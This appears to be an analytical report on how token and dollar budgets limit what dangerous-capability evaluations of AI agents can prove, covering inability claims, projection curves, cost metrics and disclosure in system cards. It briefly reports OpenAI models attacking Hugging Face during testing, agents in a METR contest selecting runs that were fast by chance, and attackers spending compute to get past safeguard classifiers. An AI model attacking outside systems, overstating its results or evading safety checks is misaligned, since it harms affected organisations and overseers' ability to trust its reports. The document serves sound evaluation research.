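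In other fields, people may keep their successes secret. A criminal group that used an agent to break into a bank would not publish the result, and a developer might keep quiet about a dangerous capability. The lack of published successes at $10,000 per task is therefore weak evidence that there have been none.

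## What a low score can support in a safety claim

A developer that wants to release a model because it scored low on dangerous tasks has to argue that a model that failed in the test would also fail in the real world. The conclusion, that the model is safe in some respect because it cannot do a given harmful task, is an inability claim. These claims matter because the large AI companies have policies under which they add safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that "if-then commitments" of this kind rely on accurate evaluations, and worries that current evaluations are not mature enough to support them.

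### The premises of an inability claim

Suppose a developer claims that a certain actor could not use its model to take over a company network. To support this with test scores, the developer needs four premises:

1. The tasks represent the threat, so a model that could carry out the real attack would also do well on the test.
2. The testers elicited the model well, so the score is close to the best it can do within the test's budget.
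3. The budget matched or exceeded what the actor could spend.
4. The score fell below the level considered dangerous, with a margin for error.

If any of these is false, a model that failed the test may still be able to help the actor. Testers seldom run the harmful task itself. They usually use substitute tasks to measure skills that a model would need first, so how well the test matches the threat is partly a matter of judgement.

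A small test budget directly breaks the premise about the actor's spending, and it can weaken the other premises too. A tester who chooses a scaffold based on short runs doesn't learn whether its summaries lose information in long ones. Testers may also be tempted to drop long tasks because nearly every attempt would fail under a small cap, even though those tasks may be the most like a real attack. A score at half the danger level may leave too little margin if it rises quickly with budget, and testers can't judge this without measuring how fast it rises.

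*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defines the "evidential ceiling" of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can change a belief under a fixed testing budget. A similar calculation shows how a token cap affects the strength of a clean result as evidence. Suppose an assessor is undecided between two hypotheses. One is that the model cannot do a task at all. The other is that it succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The model then fails ten times in a row.

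At 2 million tokens, a capable model would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time. Ten failures therefore multiply the odds that the model lacks the ability by only 1.7, and an assessor who started at 50% should be about 63% confident. At 50 million tokens, a capable model would fail all ten only 2.8% of the time, so the same result multiplies the odds by 35 and raises the assessor's confidence from 50% to 97%. If a capable model could never succeed within 2 million tokens, the factor at that budget would be exactly 1, and even a thousand failures would provide no evidence of inability.

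### UK AISI's illustration in dollars

A larger token budget could carry a model across a threshold in a risk assessment. UK AISI illustrates this with success rates of 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If a policy required extra safeguards at a 10% success rate, only the larger test would trigger them. If every doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, as it roughly did in UK AISI's sweeps, the model would cross 10% at just under 4 million tokens.

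UK AISI's runs with the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average. At a 30% success rate, that is about $33 per success. This figure is only an illustration, because it combines a hypothetical success rate with an average cost from real runs on many different tasks. But even at $60 per run, the most any of those runs could have cost, the same success rate would mean $200 per success.

The 5% result was less reassuring than it looked anyway, because an actor can try more than once. If cost is proportional to tokens, an attempt with 2 million tokens costs 40 cents. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the actor needs 20 attempts on average, which cost $8. A threshold for the success rate of a single attempt therefore means little unless the assessor also knows how many attempts the actor can make.

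### Noam Brown on a $10 million budget

Noam Brown (not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*), an OpenAI researcher who worked on its reasoning models, has made the best-known argument that safety tests ignore this problem. In *RL for LLMs*, his slides for a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) calls safety evaluations "broken" because testers typically spend less than $100, while a dedicated state actor can easily spend $10 million on inference.

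In the No Priors interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown says that developers wrote many of their safety policies around the time of ChatGPT, when the budget hardly mattered. GPT-3 could not have done much more with $10 million than with $10. Now a model's capability depends on how much money someone spends on it, so a policy has to specify a budget. Brown says that existing policies do not really address this, although some do better than others.

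In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a machine-learning conference, Brown proposes that testers plot performance against compute up to a budget they can afford, then project what the model would do with more. He does not think they should run each model until it stops improving, because the best models can work productively for weeks and developers release a new one every two or three months, so the next model arrives before anyone reaches that point. He also calls for developers to update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. He takes no side on whether developers should still release a model that might be dangerous at very large budgets.

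The gap he describes, from $100 to $10 million, is a factor of 100,000, or nearly 17 doublings, whereas UK AISI's sweep from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens covered just over four. The slides give no source for the $100, though it fits UK AISI's costs if it refers to a single attempt.

It is also hard to spend $10 million on one agent. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports from a UK AISI paper that Claude Opus 4.6's best run at The Last Ones, the simulated company network, cost about $80 and took around ten hours. At $8 an hour, a single agent would need more than 140 years to spend $10 million. An actor who wanted to spend it within a month would have to run about 1,700 agents in parallel. The results of a $10 million budget therefore depend mainly on how much agents gain from parallel attempts or from working together, which a curve for one agent's long run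 cannot show.

Brown's evidence that large budgets would reveal hidden abilities comes from mathematics. After OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, other people got GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, to produce the disproof. They asked it to list possible approaches, picked a promising one and told it to explore further. Brown infers that a general scaffold could have tried every approach on the list, and that someone could have disproved the conjecture this way before OpenAI did. He estimates very roughly that this would have cost $1,000 to $100,000.

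That inference is incomplete. The people who steered GPT-5.5, like those who later tried Claude Mythos on the problem, already knew the answer, so they could recognise the promising approach. A scaffold without that knowledge would have had to tell a real disproof from many flawed ones. Nobody seems to have tested such a scaffold, so the example makes hidden abilities plausible but does not establish how large a test budget would be needed to reveal them.

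### Products that add compute to a tested model

A developer may sell a version of a model that uses more compute than the version it tested. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more compute. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) point out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that the system card, the safety report published with a model, covered only Thinking. They noticed this gap in system cards after accidentally spending $6,000 running an earlier Pro model on a biology benchmark, where it did much better than they had expected.

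Readers of the post then commented that GPT-5 Pro was probably not a separate model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes Pro as the Thinking model with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. The comments also quote a passage from the card in which OpenAI says it regarded its safety results for GPT-5 Thinking as "strong proxies" for Pro and did not repeat most of the tests.

A customer can imitate Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. An assessment of the ordinary model should therefore cover Pro too, but it does so only if the testers gave the ordinary model at least as much compute as Pro uses. If they gave it less, its low score does not support a safety claim about either one.

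OpenAI made an exception for biology and tested the Pro version as well, because GPT-5 Thinking was close to the company's "High" threshold there and parallel compute can raise scores further. Testing the Pro version only near a threshold is a reasonable way to save money if the developer knows roughly how much the extra compute can add. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had objected more broadly to the handling of an earlier Pro model, arguing that a system card should cover the whole system because the model is not the only thing that matters.

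### What OpenAI's policy accepts about low scores

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which safeguards the company expects to need for more capable models and how it will confirm that they are sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the framework as treating any one-time elicitation of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound. It also describes cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives".

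If a score is a lower bound, it can show that a model has reached a threshold, but it cannot show by itself that the model is below one. To show that, the developer also needs an estimate of how far the score might rise. An inability claim therefore depends as much on the budgets chosen for the two kinds of test, and on whose spending those budgets are meant to match, as on the scores.

OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the European Union's AI Act. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on compute thresholds set in law. The Act's threshold refers to the computation used to train a model. Whether a user spends $10 or $10 million on running the model doesn't affect whether it meets that threshold, so the threshold cannot substitute for a test budget.

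The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework outdated for its current work. The company had written most of it by the end of 2023. The immediate reasons for the rewrite were GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities and an attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face during testing. Neither concerns test budgets directly, but OpenAI could use the rewrite to say which budgets its tests should cover.

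### Projecting beyond the largest test

Like Brown, Cerruti wants testers to project. *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* proposes that they make compute part of the threat model, the description of who might attack and how. Testers would estimate the risk at several levels of effort and attach the conditions to each safety claim. For example, a developer might say that the model failed all ten attempts at $100 each, with a stated scaffold and no human help, and that the developer expects the same result for an actor with $1,000. That expectation is a forecast, so it needs evidence beyond the ten measured failures.

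UK AISI's illustration shows that different curves can fit the same two measurements. The table extends three curves that all pass through 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. It assumes that an attempt costs $10 at 50 million tokens and that cost rises in proportion to tokens. The S-curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the budget.

| Cost of one attempt | Straight line | S-curve | Plateau at 30% |
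|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| $100 | 48% | 66% | 30% |
| $1,000 | 66% | 90% | 30% |
| $10,000 | 84% | 97% | 30% |

At $100 the forecasts already differ by 36 points. The straight line must also eventually be wrong, because it passes 100% at about $82,000 and gives 137% for Brown's $10 million. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay by Ord, notes that results on such charts typically look linear between about 20% and 80%, but cannot stay linear throughout. A line that starts at 5% begins below that range, where scores may still be rising slowly, so it could be too low in the middle as well as too high at the end.

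*When Agents Slow Down* provides evidence of a bend in the relationship between token budget and performance. It tests four agent systems on four benchmarks, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and rates their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. Independent attempts are a convenient baseline because each tenfold increase in their number adds exactly 400 points, since the larger set is ten times as likely as the smaller one to contain the best solution.

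The agents kept producing better solutions up to 100 million tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank. Past a certain budget, starting fresh sessions added more than extending the current one. A line fitted to the steep part of the curve will therefore overestimate what a single session can achieve, though not necessarily what an actor with money can achieve by switching to fresh sessions. A projection for such an actor should use whichever method works better at each budget. The Elo results measure the relative quality of solutions, so they cannot be converted directly into the chance of completing an attack.

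Forecasting is easier for repeated attempts than for long ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would respond to each request in a sample with an unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of requests, and they used this trend to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

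The method suits a danger that comes from many separate tries, because it uses small probabilities that a simple count of successes would record as zero. It does not cover an agent that gets further by working longer and building on what it has found. The probabilities are also harder to estimate for agents. A tester can cheaply sample thousands of short replies to a request, but an agent run of 50 million tokens costs $10 or more.

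Projections from low-budget runs fail if those runs contain no successes. In the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra would have solved none of the 68 conjectures with a cap of $200, but it solved two with $300. A curve fitted to the results at $200 would have been flat at zero. Measuring partial progress can help, as on The Last Ones, where a tester can count completed steps, but a proof attempt has no obvious intermediate score.

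A change of scaffold can make the fit obsolete. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models how an agent's performance rises using a scaling exponent that depends on the model, prompting, tools, procedure and type of task. The exponent should therefore be measured at the budgets that matter, but projection is supposed to spare the tester from running tests at those budgets. Nobody who had seen only Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores under the Standard harness would have predicted that it would reach about 98% under another harness for less money. A new model also invalidates the fit, especially if Tillman is right that developers are learning to extend the range over which their models use compute well.

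Testers can at least check a projection on data they already have. If they have run an agent to 50 million tokens, they can fit the curve to the part below 5 million and see whether it predicts the rest. A method that misses by ten points over one tenfold increase in tokens can't be trusted over five such increases. UK AISI lists as an open question whether low-budget runs can predict performance at high budgets, and is developing methods for this. Brown also says there has been little research on it.

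For now, projections support warnings better than reassurance. If several plausible curves cross the danger level within an actor's budget, the developer has good reason to run the expensive test or add safeguards. The developer learns much less if all the curves stay below that level, because the next scaffold or a group of tasks that agents solve only at larger budgets could make them all wrong.

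### Why the gap may matter less

Several arguments suggest that a low score can be reassuring even if the test budget was smaller than the actor's.

High costs deter attackers, since few people have $10 million and those who do will not spend it on an attack worth less. But by Cerruti's point about incentives, a large enough payoff justifies large spending. An actor who cares only about money gains on average if the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost. At $33 per success, almost any payoff is enough. At $44,000, the average cost per solved conjecture in the Erdős tests, a hobbyist would give up, but a gang expecting a million-dollar ransom would keep going.

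A better version of the argument from cost compares the agent with what the actor could do without it. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, a state with $10 million can buy about 40 years of one expert's working time, and many states already employ such experts. An agent might add fairly little to what these states can do. It could add much more for someone with $10,000, who can pay an expert for only two weeks and may not be able to find one willing to break the law. The model therefore does not always make the most difference for the actor with the largest budget, so a safety claim needs to specify which actor it covers.

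Some attacks also need speed or stealth. The ten-hour Opus run completed 22 of 32 steps, which Bowley estimates at roughly six hours of human work, so an expert would have been faster. Spending more would not necessarily speed up the run, because many steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and it would not hide a long run from defenders. But much of the preparation for an attack needs neither speed nor stealth. For example, an attacker can search a widely used program for flaws on its own computers for weeks without alerting anyone. A developer whose safety claim relies on the agent being too slow should state the deadline in the claim and test the agent with that deadline and a generous token budget.

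Testers could add a safety margin to a low score if they knew how large to make it. In UK AISI's illustration, they would have to multiply the score by six to cover the increase from 2 million to 50 million tokens, but no single factor works for every kind of task. HealthBench needs hardly any margin for tokens because models levelled off within the usual budget. On the Erdős conjectures, the earlier score was zero, so no multiplier would have given Astra's later score. Testers can avoid this problem by adding the margin to the budget instead, for example by running the agent with $1,000 to cover an actor with $100. The margin has to be large enough for the newest models, which gained more from extra compute than older ones did on several benchmarks.

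Testers cannot afford to test at every budget. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers struggling with rising compute costs and the pace of development, and some get far less time before a release than they used to. Brown adds that even with enough money, the only sure way to learn what an agent can do in a month is to run it for a month.

Testers do not need to run every task at every budget. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how researchers cut the compute for a large benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. They ran small tests first and used more compute only on the top candidates. An inability claim depends on a model's level of performance rather than its ranking, and small budgets understate that level. Testers can still save compute by running all the tasks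 on a small budget, then using a much larger budget for those where a success would change the decision. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that applies a similar idea to repeated runs, continuing where the results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise enough.

If the developer still can't test at the actor's budget, it has to make a smaller claim. High cost explains why nobody has tested the model at $100,000, but it isn't evidence that the model would fail at that budget. The developer can still claim inability for actors who can spend up to the tested amount, and rely on safeguards against those who can spend more. Mahajan takes this view of GPT-5.4 Pro, and considers it highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because of protections such as classifiers that detect dangerous requests. But Cerruti points out that an attacker can also spend compute on getting past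 safeguards, by generating many versions of a prompt or using other models to improve the attack.

### Falling prices after release

An actor's budget in dollars buys more tokens as prices fall, so an inability claim can expire even if the model does not change. Suppose a tester shows that an agent fails with $1,000 per attempt. If the price per token then falls to a tenth, the same $1,000 buys ten times as many tokens, a budget that nobody tested. On the straight line fitted to UK AISI's illustration, a tenfold increase in tokens adds about 18 percentage points. For the claim to hold after such a price drop, the tester would need to test at $10,000 per attempt today.

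Brown expects much steeper declines. He suggests in his slides that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, which is 10,000 times less. In the interview, he guesses that the cost of disproving the unit distance conjecture falls by a factor of 10 to 100 with each new model. Four tenfold drops would give the same 10,000, so the two guesses agree at the lower end of that range. Both are rough, and he gives no data for either.

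Most of such a decline in cost would come from better models rather than cheaper tokens. A new model gets its own assessment, so its efficiency does not by itself undermine the claim about the old one, but it does shorten the time for which cost offers protection. Brown sees an advantage for developers, who can spend heavily on today's model to find out early what cheap models will do later, and use the time to prepare.

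The remaining danger from the old model depends on who controls it. If it runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test when compute prices fall or a better scaffold appears, and can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the result has changed. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone with a copy can keep running it at future compute prices. A claim that such a model can't do something therefore has to hold at those prices from the day the weights are released.

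## Comparing assessments and choosing a budget

People mostly use scores for comparison, for example between two models or between this year's models and last year's. If the budgets differ, or if both are too small, the comparison can mislead even when every score is accurate.

### When the budget decides the ranking

Suppose an older model solves 40% of a set of tasks with 1 million tokens per task and 45% with 50 million. A newer model solves 35% with 1 million and 65% with 50 million. The table shows all four possible comparisons between the two models.

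| | Newer model, 1 million tokens | Newer model, 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, 1 million tokens | Older leads by 5 points | Newer leads by 25 points |
| Older model, 50 million tokens | Older leads by 10 points | Newer leads by 20 points |

A tester who gave both models 1 million tokens would conclude that the newer one was slightly worse. If both scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget, they are equal at about 2.2 million tokens, and the newer model leads at larger budgets. A reader could make either of the two comparisons with unequal budgets by taking the scores from different reports.

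McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets, over a large range that all the models share. The range matters as much as the matching, because a different model does better in each of the two matched comparisons in the table.

Noam Brown reports that GPT-5.5 looked only a little better than GPT-5.4 when each ran at its maximum setting, but was much better at equal token use. If using more tokens does not lower a score, GPT-5.4 must have used more tokens than GPT-5.5 at the maximum setting. OpenAI similarly reports that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on three coding tests while using fewer tokens. Brown works for OpenAI, so both accounts come from the developer.

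The same number of tokens cost more with GPT-5.5, however. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, GPT-5.5 launched at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.5 needed 40% fewer tokens for a task, the task would still cost 20% more. Someone with a fixed sum to spend would therefore see a smaller improvement than in the comparison at equal tokens.

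### Tokens, dollars, hours and turns

Tokens are the most direct measure of how much a model reads and writes, but the same text can take more tokens for one model than for another because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one model's tokenizer turns a file into 10,000 tokens and another's turns it into 13,000, a cap of 1 million tokens lets the first model read the file 100 times and the second about 77 times.

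Token counts also leave out the agent's other costs. When METR (2026) had agents speed up the training of a small language model, running the experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. In the security tests in *Beyond Success Rate*, one request for a web domain's ownership history cost $1.29, more than the $1.16 GPT-5.5 spent on average for each hacking challenge it solved.

A dollar figure can include all of these costs, and dollars are what an actor has to budget. But prices change over time and differ between providers, and an actor who owns the hardware pays a different amount.

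A dollar figure can also depend on a hidden assumption about prices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* finds that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming that both models cost the same per token. This is effectively a comparison of token use. Adamczewski and Bloom found that Astra's actual prices were about twice Sol's, so Astra saves money only if it uses less than about half as many tokens.

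Measuring a budget in hours is useful when there is a deadline, but it doesn't account for how many agents were working. A hundred agents in parallel can use a hundred times as much compute in ten hours as one agent can. Counting turns also hides how much compute was used, because one turn may be a short command and another may involve thousands of tokens of reasoning. Turn counts are still useful when each action carries a risk, as on a network where any command might set off an alarm.

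| Question | Main unit | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new model better than the old one? | Total tokens, at several budgets | Prices, and how the tester counted tokens |
| What could someone achieve with a given sum? | Dollars, including tools and experiments | The date and the token count |
| Could an agent finish before a deadline? | Hours | The number of agents in parallel |
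| How far could an agent get before someone noticed? | Turns, or actions on the target | The number of tokens per turn |

### Four ways to summarise a curve

A full capability curve is the best basis for comparison, but readers often want a single number. *Metrics of Agent Ability*, which Tom Cunningham of METR published in July 2026, reviews the options. Four of them cover most uses, and the invented pair of models illustrates the first three.

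Assessments usually compare agents' scores at a fixed budget, such as 40% against 35% at 1 million tokens. This works well if the agents' score curves are nearly flat at the chosen budget, because a different budget would then give much the same answer. It fails if the scores are still rising, and especially if the curves cross.

Score at the plateau is the score a model has reached once its curve is flat enough. This avoids an arbitrary budget, but the tester has to decide what counts as flat. If the threshold is one percentage point per doubling of the budget, the older model, which gains about 0.9 points per doubling, has already reached its plateau at 1 million tokens, with 40%. The newer model gains 5.3 points per doubling and never reaches a plateau in the test, so it has no score on this measure. With a threshold of half a point, neither model would have a score.

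Expenditure at fixed score is the amount an agent has to spend to reach a given result. On the straight lines, the older model needs 1 million tokens to reach 40% and the newer one needs 1.9 million. To reach 45%, the older model needs 50 million and the newer one only 3.7 million. Which model needs fewer tokens therefore depends on the target. For a target of 60%, the newer model needs about 26 million tokens, while the older model has no measured value and perhaps could not reach that score on any budget. METR notes that researchers often use this metric to track falling costs. It works best if a new model does everything its predecessor did with a fixed fraction of the spending.

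An agent's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which it still achieves at least as much as people would with the same money. Suppose people can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 of their time. An agent finds a 1% improvement for $500, reaches 1.2% by $1,500, and then finds nothing more. People would need $3,000 to reach 1.2%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. A buyer with between $500 and $3,000 to spend gets more from the agent, while a buyer with more than $3,000 does better to hire people.

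A buyer who can use both the agent and people would switch to people much earlier. The first $500 spent on the agent buys work worth $2,500, a saving of $2,000, but the next $1,000 buys work worth only $500. METR proposes this maximum saving as a separate metric that is closer to the agent's economic value.

METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two frequent contributors told METR, in effect, that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then had agents start from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. The upper figure corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.2%.

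The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their final programs again, because the agents had picked runs that were fast by chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

A buyer can't double the gain by running an agent twice. According to METR, this is because an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found them, more runs turn up little that is new, while people continue to find other kinds. If so, an agent will also have a shorter horizon on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

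The metric depends on a reliable estimate of what people would achieve, and METR calls its estimate highly uncertain. If a 1% improvement really costs people $5,000, the agent in the invented example has a horizon of $6,000 instead of $3,000. METR expects such errors to affect the ranking of models less than the dollar figures.

The horizon also breaks down as a measure when agents approach human efficiency. Suppose an agent finds a 0.2% improvement almost for free and then pays $2,600 for each further 1%, compared with $2,500 for people. Its horizon is $13,000. If its cost per 1% falls by $50, to $2,550, the horizon nearly doubles to $25,500. If the agent costs less than people at every budget, the curves never cross and there is no horizon. In that case, METR suggests comparing how much people and agents each have to spend to reach the same score.

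The horizon helps safety assessors because it accounts for what an actor could do without the model. But it applies best to tasks whose scores improve gradually, and it measures agents working alone. An attack may succeed or fail all at once, and the attacker may have an expert steer the agent.

### Choosing a budget

The choice of test budget should start from who would use the agent and for what. For a company that wants to automate a routine job, the relevant budget is what the job is worth. For a safety claim about a criminal group with $10,000 and one target, the relevant budget is $10,000, and the tester has to consider how the group might spend it. Five hundred attempts at $20 each cost the same as ten at $1,000 each, but the two may reveal different abilities.

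METR points out that giving every task the same budget differs from varying the budget by difficulty while keeping the same average. An attacker with $1,000 and a hundred possible targets could spend $2 on each, then put the remaining $800 into the few that look promising. A test capped at $10 per task would not show what this strategy achieves.

Next, the tester can run a pilot sweep on a small sample of easy and hard tasks, with a cap well above the one they expect to need. To see whether scores are still rising at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score there with the score at half the cap:

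slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. The newer model in the invented pair follows a straight line, scoring 59.7% at 25 million tokens and 65% at 50 million. Dividing the 5.3-point difference by 0.301 gives a slope of almost 18 points, so the cap is clearly too low to show the model's limit.

A small pilot can't measure this slope precisely. With five attempts at each of 20 tasks, a single success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 3.3 points. Even with no such successes, the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with late successes in about 3% of attempts, or a slope of about 10 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A pilot can therefore show that a cap is too low much more easily than that it is high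 enough.

The same pilot shows which budget gives the lowest cost per success, and UK AISI suggests this as an efficient budget. It is also a reasonable guess at what an economical actor would spend per attempt, but finding the agent's limit takes some attempts with much larger budgets.

Testers can save the longest runs for the hardest tasks. If an attempt ends when the agent succeeds, a higher token cap increases token use mainly on tasks the agent fails. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and never solves 40 of them. Repeating all five attempts at those 40 tasks with a cap of 50 million could take 10 billion tokens. Repeating only the ten tasks whose solution would change a safety decision could take 2.5 billion. The tester should choose those ten for their relevance to the decision. Choosing tasks because the agent nearly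 solved them would make the gain from longer runs look larger than it is for the whole set.

UK AISI now tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve more than once, has stopped rising with more compute. A published minimum would give small testers a target and readers a reason to discount scores from tests run below it.

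The check is less reliable on very hard tasks, where success can stay at zero for a long time and then rise, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős conjectures. Evaluators also have to update a minimum informative budget for new models, which may keep improving at budgets where older ones stopped.

### The case for a tight budget

*Beyond Success Rate*, by contrast, argues for scoring agents at a realistic cost limit when they work for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. Such a team has many alerts to investigate and pays for every search and model call, so this score is more useful to it than the best result an agent can reach with generous spending.

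The tests behind this argument compared attack tasks from Cybench with defence tasks, in which agents searched a fictional company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two incidents. With the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash, raising the spending cap on Cybench from $0.80 to $2.10 lifted the success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%, or about seven points per doubling. On the defence questions, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised the score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although the agent made about 11% more tool calls.

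The defence questions may exaggerate the difference. They are public and several years old, and models could answer a substantial share of them without looking at the logs, which leaves less room for a larger budget to help. On 23 of the 31 questions, the agents also received background from earlier parts of the investigation. A team investigating an unfamiliar incident from the beginning might gain more from extra spending.

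The argument for a cost limit is sound for buyers, but it does not apply to claims about what attackers can do, because success at attack tasks rose with spending in the paper's own results. If attackers gain more from extra spending than defenders do, a test with small, equal budgets will make the two sides look more evenly matched than they would be at high spending.

### What recent reports disclose

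A reader can correct for a small budget only if the report states it. In a March 2026 post on its work with Irregular, UK AISI called for testers to disclose limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. The table shows how fully five reports disclose these limits in their written descriptions of a test. The row for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks.

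| Report | Tokens | Turns | Attempts per task | Scaffold | Feedback to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | No limit given | No limit given | 5, combined | Tools and files only | Not stated |
| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra | No limit given | No limit given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| UK AISI and Irregular, March 2026 | 50 million (UK AISI) | 1,000 (Irregular) | Not stated | Compaction | Not stated |
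| McFadyen and colleagues, main tests | 5 to 30 million | No limit given | 5 per feedback condition | Described | With and without |
| *Beyond Success Rate* | Dollar cap instead | No limit given | 3 | Described | Hints after wrong answers, on defence tasks |

Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the hardest group, "Elite". It concludes that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But because it doesn't give the budget or the number of attempts, a reader can't tell whether Astra failed the Elite challenges because of its own limits or the test's.

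OpenAI warns in the system card that its results are a lower bound and that longer runs, among other changes, could reveal more. The card does give the number of attempts on ExploitBench, which readers need because the score combines them. The model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the agent running its own code on the target. Comparing Astra's 100% with another model's single-attempt score would therefore exaggerate the gap.

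Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI reports a result as a function of budget. It plots Astra's success at resisting attacks meant to trick it into giving harmful help against the number of attacks, where success means withstanding all of them. A test of dangerous capabilities could use the same format, with the number of attempts or tokens on the horizontal axis.

Disclosure also varies within a single announcement. According to the survey by McFadyen and colleagues, Anthropic's launch material for Claude Mythos Preview gives a token limit, a time limit and the number of submissions for Terminal-Bench, but none of these for SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 launch material gives no limits for either benchmark. Of the 61 sources in the survey, 57 state no turn limit, 57 state no cost limit, and 34 do not say how many attempts the model made at each task. Some of these tests probably had no turn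 or cost limit, but readers can't tell which.

Refusals should also be disclosed, because they can look like inability. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of its attempts and scored 9.4%. OpenAI reports two scores in its biology tests to account for refusals. On 60 questions about laboratory work, Astra scored 63% as tested, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI uses the expert baseline of 80% as a warning level, so whether Astra exceeded it depended on how OpenAI counted refusals.

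### The minimum for a comparable report

For another tester to compare a result with their own, a report has to state at least the following:

- The exact model version, its reasoning setting, and how often it refused.
- Every limit that could end an attempt, including time limits and the context window. For tokens, the report should say whether the count includes input, stored input and reasoning.
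- The number of attempts per task and how the score combines them, the number of submissions per attempt, and what the agent learned after each one.
- The scaffold and tools, including any compaction, and whether the agent knew its budget.
- The prices on the date of the test and the total cost, with failed attempts, paid tools and experiments included.
- The score at the cap and at half the cap, and the share of failed attempts that reached the cap.

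The last item requires no new runs, because a tester who has logged when each success occurred can calculate both scores from existing attempts.
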